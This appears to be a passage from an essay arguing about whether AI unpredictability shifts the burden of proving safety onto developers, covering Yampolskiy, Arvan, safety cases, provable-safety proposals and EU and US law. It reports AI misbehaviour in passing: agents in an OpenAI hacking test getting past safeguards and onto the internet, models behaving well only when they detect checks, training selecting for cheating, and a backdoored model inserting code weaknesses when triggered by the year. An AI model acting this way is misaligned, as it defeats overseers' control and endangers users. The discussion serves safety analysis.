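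Premise 1 is also weaker than it looks. The share of programs that look complex depends on which programs one counts, and nobody has proved that even Rule 30 lacks a shortcut. The premise is most plausible for predicting a system's exact state, but safety usually depends on a coarse feature of the system's behavior or a guarantee about it.

### Wolfram on AI

Wolfram accepts the first two premises. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, excerpted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, he says that no set of constraints on AI systems will let people know everything that will happen, because irreducibility means "there will always be an unexpected consequence".

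Walker also asked Wolfram whether irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram said yes, but his reason was that people and cultures disagree about what they aspire to, which would be just as true if every program were easy to predict. He suggested writing down a couple of hundred possible principles, such as that an AI must always have an owner, and letting people choose among them. He expected some of the choices to turn out badly.

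In Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, Wolfram says that people could restrict an AI to doing what they want and can predict, but then "it can't do very much". He treats unpredictability as unavoidable in a useful system, so from the same premises he reaches almost the opposite policy to making developers prove safety first.

One of his own examples suggests that the choice is less stark, because how much usefulness is lost depends on the guarantee. When he connected ChatGPT to his computer so that it could run code there, he worried that it might log into his accounts and send emails. He could have blocked it from changing any files, but it would then have done much less useful work. If that restriction held, it would guarantee that the program changed no files, without anyone having to predict what code it would write.

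### Trained systems are not random programs

A program chosen at random would almost never answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. A language model nearly always does, because its developers adjusted billions of numbers until it gave answers like that. The behavior of most programs is therefore a poor guide to the behavior of a trained system. Wolfram similarly told Reason that a raw computational system can do a huge number of things people don't care about, and that training pulls it in human directions. He also thinks language models have shown that language is easier to predict than people had assumed.

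But training selects only for behaviour that affects the training score. If an agent can raise its score by cheating, training may select for cheating. Two networks can also do equally well on the training data but behave differently on new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires a scientific understanding of how training data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. Nobody has such an understanding of a large model yet.

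A trained system can also run computations that have no known shortcut. If you ask an agent to run Rule 30 for a million steps and report the centre cell, nobody knows how to predict its answer without doing about as much computation. In this sense premise 2 is true, but the answer isn't dangerous. People worry about what the agent will do with their files and bank accounts, and we can infer very little about that from irreducibility.

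### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes an argument that doesn't rely on premise 1. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims to prove that people can't precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals.

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person could make the same decisions.
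3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person by definition, so no person can predict its decisions.

People can predict a decision without being able to come up with it. A student who has seen the answer sheet can predict every answer the professor will give, even if they couldn't work out the answers themselves. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, someone who wrote down that move yesterday can predict it when the position comes up again.

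Testers run a copy of a system in isolation to see what it does. Yampolskiy could object that this is cheating, because the program had to make the decision first, but it still gives testers the information they need. Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that Alice needs only a bit more computing power than Bob to predict him, which the time hierarchy theorem allows. She must also keep her prediction from Bob, because he might do something else if he knew it.

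Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states a more careful version, in which people can't predict a superhuman chess program's exact moves without a machine's help. But as a reader commented, a person with enough time and paper could work through the program's calculations by hand. So the principle describes a real limit on what people can do in their heads in a reasonable time, though better tools can extend that limit.

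Even if the proof worked, it would show only that people can't predict every decision. That would be true of a system that surprised them once in a million decisions. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical predictions can still be better than random. He also quotes people who expect to predict much more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, thinks a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possible futures.

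Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100% safe, though it can be safer. To reach that conclusion from his proof, he needs something like premise 3, because a system's surprising actions could all be harmless. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses the same proof to help argue that people can't control advanced AI. But in a journal article on the control problem, Yampolskiy writes that nobody knows with any confidence whether it can be solved.

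### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the reply he got from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much smarter character would think of.

Yet we can often predict how things will turn out for someone smarter than us. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew that the moves would be aimed at winning and would usually succeed.

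Confidence that Deep Blue will beat you can't come from guesses about its individual moves. Suppose you give each of its possible moves a probability, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn, your predictions for the two programs are the same. But you should expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose, because a move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder when RandomBlue makes it and probably good for a reason you missed when Deep Blue makes it.

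Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can be confident of arriving, provided you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. A reader adds that a thermostat is predictable in the same way. You can't say when it will switch the heating on, because you don't know the future weather or how many people will be in the room, but you can predict the temperature.

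We can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it if we know the system's goal and know that it is competent enough to reach that goal despite obstacles. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote it into the program. Nobody writes a goal into a language model this way, and even people who have read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack disagree about what the agents were trying to do.

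Knowing the goal also doesn't reveal the side effects. Your friend will get you to the airport, but may run red lights to do it. OpenAI could confidently predict that its agents would try to score well on the hacking test, but it needed to know what else they would do along the way.

Limiting what a system can do is often easier than finding out what its goals are. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice can't imagine all the moves a strong chess program might make, but knows that it won't upset the board. And in tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. These guarantees hold because the system has few options. Yudkowsky warns that every computer is part of the real world, where it has many more options. He imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander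 to punch its opponent.

Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule. We can show that some unpredictable systems are safe by identifying what they can't do or, sometimes, what kind of system they are. For instance, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners, programs trained to copy what people do, would probably not cause human extinction. Their argument covers a whole class of programs and doesn't require predicting what any of them will do next. However, they conclude only that extinction is unlikely, and they have to rebut six arguments to the contrary. Most of these involve some part of the program taking over the rest for its own ends.

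### Arvan's argument about tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks no amount of testing can show a language model to be safe. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Before that date, every observation fits both rules.

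That date has passed and no AI has gained power over humanity, but this eliminates only one of infinitely many such rules, since anyone can write another with a later date. Arvan says that studying a network's internals doesn't help either, because researchers can examine it in only a tiny share of the situations it might face. In particular, nobody has tested how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity.

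Philosophers call this the problem of induction. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century why bread that has nourished us so far should nourish us tomorrow. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald anyone has examined fits the rule "green until some future date, then blue" as well as it fits "green". If Arvan's argument showed that nobody can trust a language model, it would also show that nobody can trust bread to nourish them. It would also undermine his own proposal to control AI as we control people, with police, armies and social incentives, because our only reason to believe that these work is that they have worked before.

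The mistake is to infer how probable a kind of rule is from the number of such rules. Suppose you think there is a 1/2 chance that a model will always be truthful, a 1/4 chance that it will start lying on day 1, a 1/8 chance that it will start on day 2, and so on. The model eventually lies in infinitely many of these possibilities and is always truthful in only one. Yet after ten truthful days, the chance that it will always be truthful rises to about 99.9%.

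These starting probabilities are an assumption, but it is reasonable to give less weight to rules with arbitrary dates. A network needs extra machinery to check the date, and training usually doesn't favor developing it.

But AI differs from emeralds in ways that make Arvan's worry more serious than Goodman's. Unlike an emerald, a model can sometimes detect when someone is examining it, and training may reward it for behaving well only when it sees signs of a check. A rule like "behave until nobody can stop you" is also less arbitrary than one that changes on a particular date. Truthful behavior, however long it lasts, isn't evidence against that rule if somebody could have stopped the model the whole time. We also have far less experience with systems like these than with bread, which people have eaten for thousands of years.

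Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that models can learn such rules. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic later found that they could use a simple measurement of the models' internal activity to predict very accurately when the models were about to misbehave. This partly answers Arvan, because two models that have behaved identically so far may still differ internally. But the researchers planted this behaviour themselves, and a rule that a model picked up by accident might be much harder to find.

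A more mathematical argument also concludes that alignment is unpredictable. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) ask whether anyone can calculate how many mistakes a model might make when it ought to give a safe answer. They treat the model as a learner that must find the right response among several candidates. With eight candidates, a learner that always sides with the majority of those remaining makes at most three mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. The lowest limit that any learner could guarantee may be smaller, but in general no fast method can even approximate it if a version of the exponential time hypothesis is true. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed a faster method for 3-SAT. If that method works, it refutes the hypothesis and the result loses its basis.

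Spelda and Stritecky see an advantage in this unpredictability because attackers can't calculate the limit either. This probably offers little protection in practice, since an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works without knowing how many mistakes the model could make.

### What the stakes decide

Suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds, −10,000 if it fails, and 0 if it is abandoned. If the chance of failure is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p) − 10,000p on average, which is positive only if p is below 1/10,001, or about 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, developers who rely on tests alone need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure is that low.

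A less cautious developer might accept fewer tests. A developer who starts out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely will estimate the rate at 1/(n + 2) after n tests without a failure, and would go ahead after about 10,000. One who already had good reason to think the system safe would need even fewer.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 depends only on the stakes, so it would be the same for a nuclear reactor with the same stakes, even if engineers understood it perfectly. If the loss from failure were only 2, the limit would be 1 in 3, and eight clean tests would be enough. A program that invents recipes may be just as unpredictable as one that runs a power grid, but it doesn't need 30,000 tests before use because its failures would do much less harm.

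Unpredictability affects how developers can show that they have met the limit. If they have a proof, or a theory that has worked well on similar systems, they may need very few tests. Otherwise they need a great many, and for the worst disasters testing alone won't work. If the failure is a single catastrophe that could happen at any time during ten years of use, each test has to cover ten years of use, and nobody can run 30,000 such tests. Developers would need other evidence, such as a good reason to think the system is incapable of causing the catastrophe.

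The best reason to make the developer provide the evidence is that it has the model, the records and the money, while other people would bear most of the harm. For example, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI for the agents' transcripts. Neither the stakes nor unpredictability determines who should have to provide the evidence.

### The case for making restrictors prove their case

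Some people would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. Their best argument is that caution can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, and it replaced much of their output by burning more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. If AI leads to new medicines, any delay will mean that some people die of diseases those medicines could have treated, though nobody will be able to identify which of them would otherwise have lived.

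The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precaution more generally. He argues that a rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm until it is proved safe would also forbid regulation, because regulation might cause serious harm too. The rule gives an answer only if one ignores either the risks of the activity or the risks of regulating it.

The stakes calculation can include these losses. Suppose that abandoning the project causes a loss of 9 instead of 0, because people would go without the cures. Going ahead is then better if p is below about 1 in 1,000, so developers need 3,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. That is still a heavy burden. To remove it, someone would have to argue that abandoning the project does about as much harm as failure, or that failure is very unlikely.

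The alternative is usually to delay a project rather than abandon it. If a year's delay reduces the benefit by 5% and the extra work halves the chance of failure, delay is worthwhile whenever the original chance was above about 1 in 100,000. But if nobody learns anything during the year, the delay only reduces the benefit. So people who want a delay should be able to say what developers would do with the time.

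Demanding proof also calls for caution for other reasons. Large companies can afford 30,000 tests more easily than small ones can, so the demand may protect them from competitors. Regulators may also ask for too much proof, because they get more blame for approving something dangerous than for holding back something useful. These are good objections to making every developer prove that every system is safe, but weaker ones to requiring proof only where failure could be catastrophic.

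### Safety cases

In some dangerous industries, companies bear the burden of proof and meet it by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator has to explain why its particular platform is safe, instead of just following a list of rules. This approach suits AI because nobody knows yet what rules AI developers should have to follow.

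In 2024 Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen described four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make that a system is safe: it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. None of these requires predicting exactly what the system will do. The first is the simplest, but it stops working as systems become more capable. The second would have failed for OpenAI's hacking test, because the agents got past the safeguards.

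In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. A safety case that a company writes only before releasing a model comes too late if something goes wrong during training, as it did when some of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet. But a company has to write a safety case for a training run before the model exists, so it would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities, and individual skills are among the hardest things to forecast.

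A safety case is also only as reliable as the people who check it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. If AI companies write their own safety cases and no one has the power to reject them, those safety cases could easily fail in the same way.

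### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want mathematical proof of safety. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only way to control AI that is at least as capable as people. They want computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets certain requirements. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could rely on a proof even if a much smarter machine had written it.

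In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that proves the AI's effects will be acceptable according to the model. The guarantee could be a limit on the probability of harm. One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order, but would make a sequence only if given a proof that the risk of harmful use is below some limit.

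The weak point of a safety proof is its model of the world, because the proof covers only what the model describes. Engineers preparing to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 used a program to check part of the rover's computer design in every situation the design allowed. The check ruled out certain errors in the design, but it didn't cover the parachute, the weather on Mars or a faulty transistor.

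The DNA example would need far more than that, because proving that a new virus is harmless would require an accurate model of what it does inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell, with about two billion atoms, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has tens of trillions of much more complicated cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the more modest idea of using AI to write ordinary software with proofs that it works, but says this is no substitute for making AI itself safe.

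Supporters reply that AI is rapidly getting better at writing proofs, so work that used to take experts years may soon take much less effort. That would help a great deal with software and computer chips, but researchers would still need laboratory experiments to learn how a new virus behaves. Even a proof that covers only one risk can be valuable, such as a proof that the software around an agent never passes on a message to the internet.

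### What the law requires

Whoever bears the burden of proof has to supply the evidence and loses if they don't. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States impose the duty to supply evidence much more than the rule that a party loses without it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how they can comply. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks are within that limit. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report justifying that finding. This is close to a safety case, but the company judges its own risks and doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw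 a model afterwards. The Act is stricter about AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, where a provider must show that a system meets certain standards before selling it. The EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires openness. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A company can be fined for breaking its plan or making false statements, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that its model is safe. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's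 approach.

A voluntary agreement goes further on paper than any of these laws, but nobody can enforce it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set limits for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. This puts both parts of the burden on the developer, but each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has met them.
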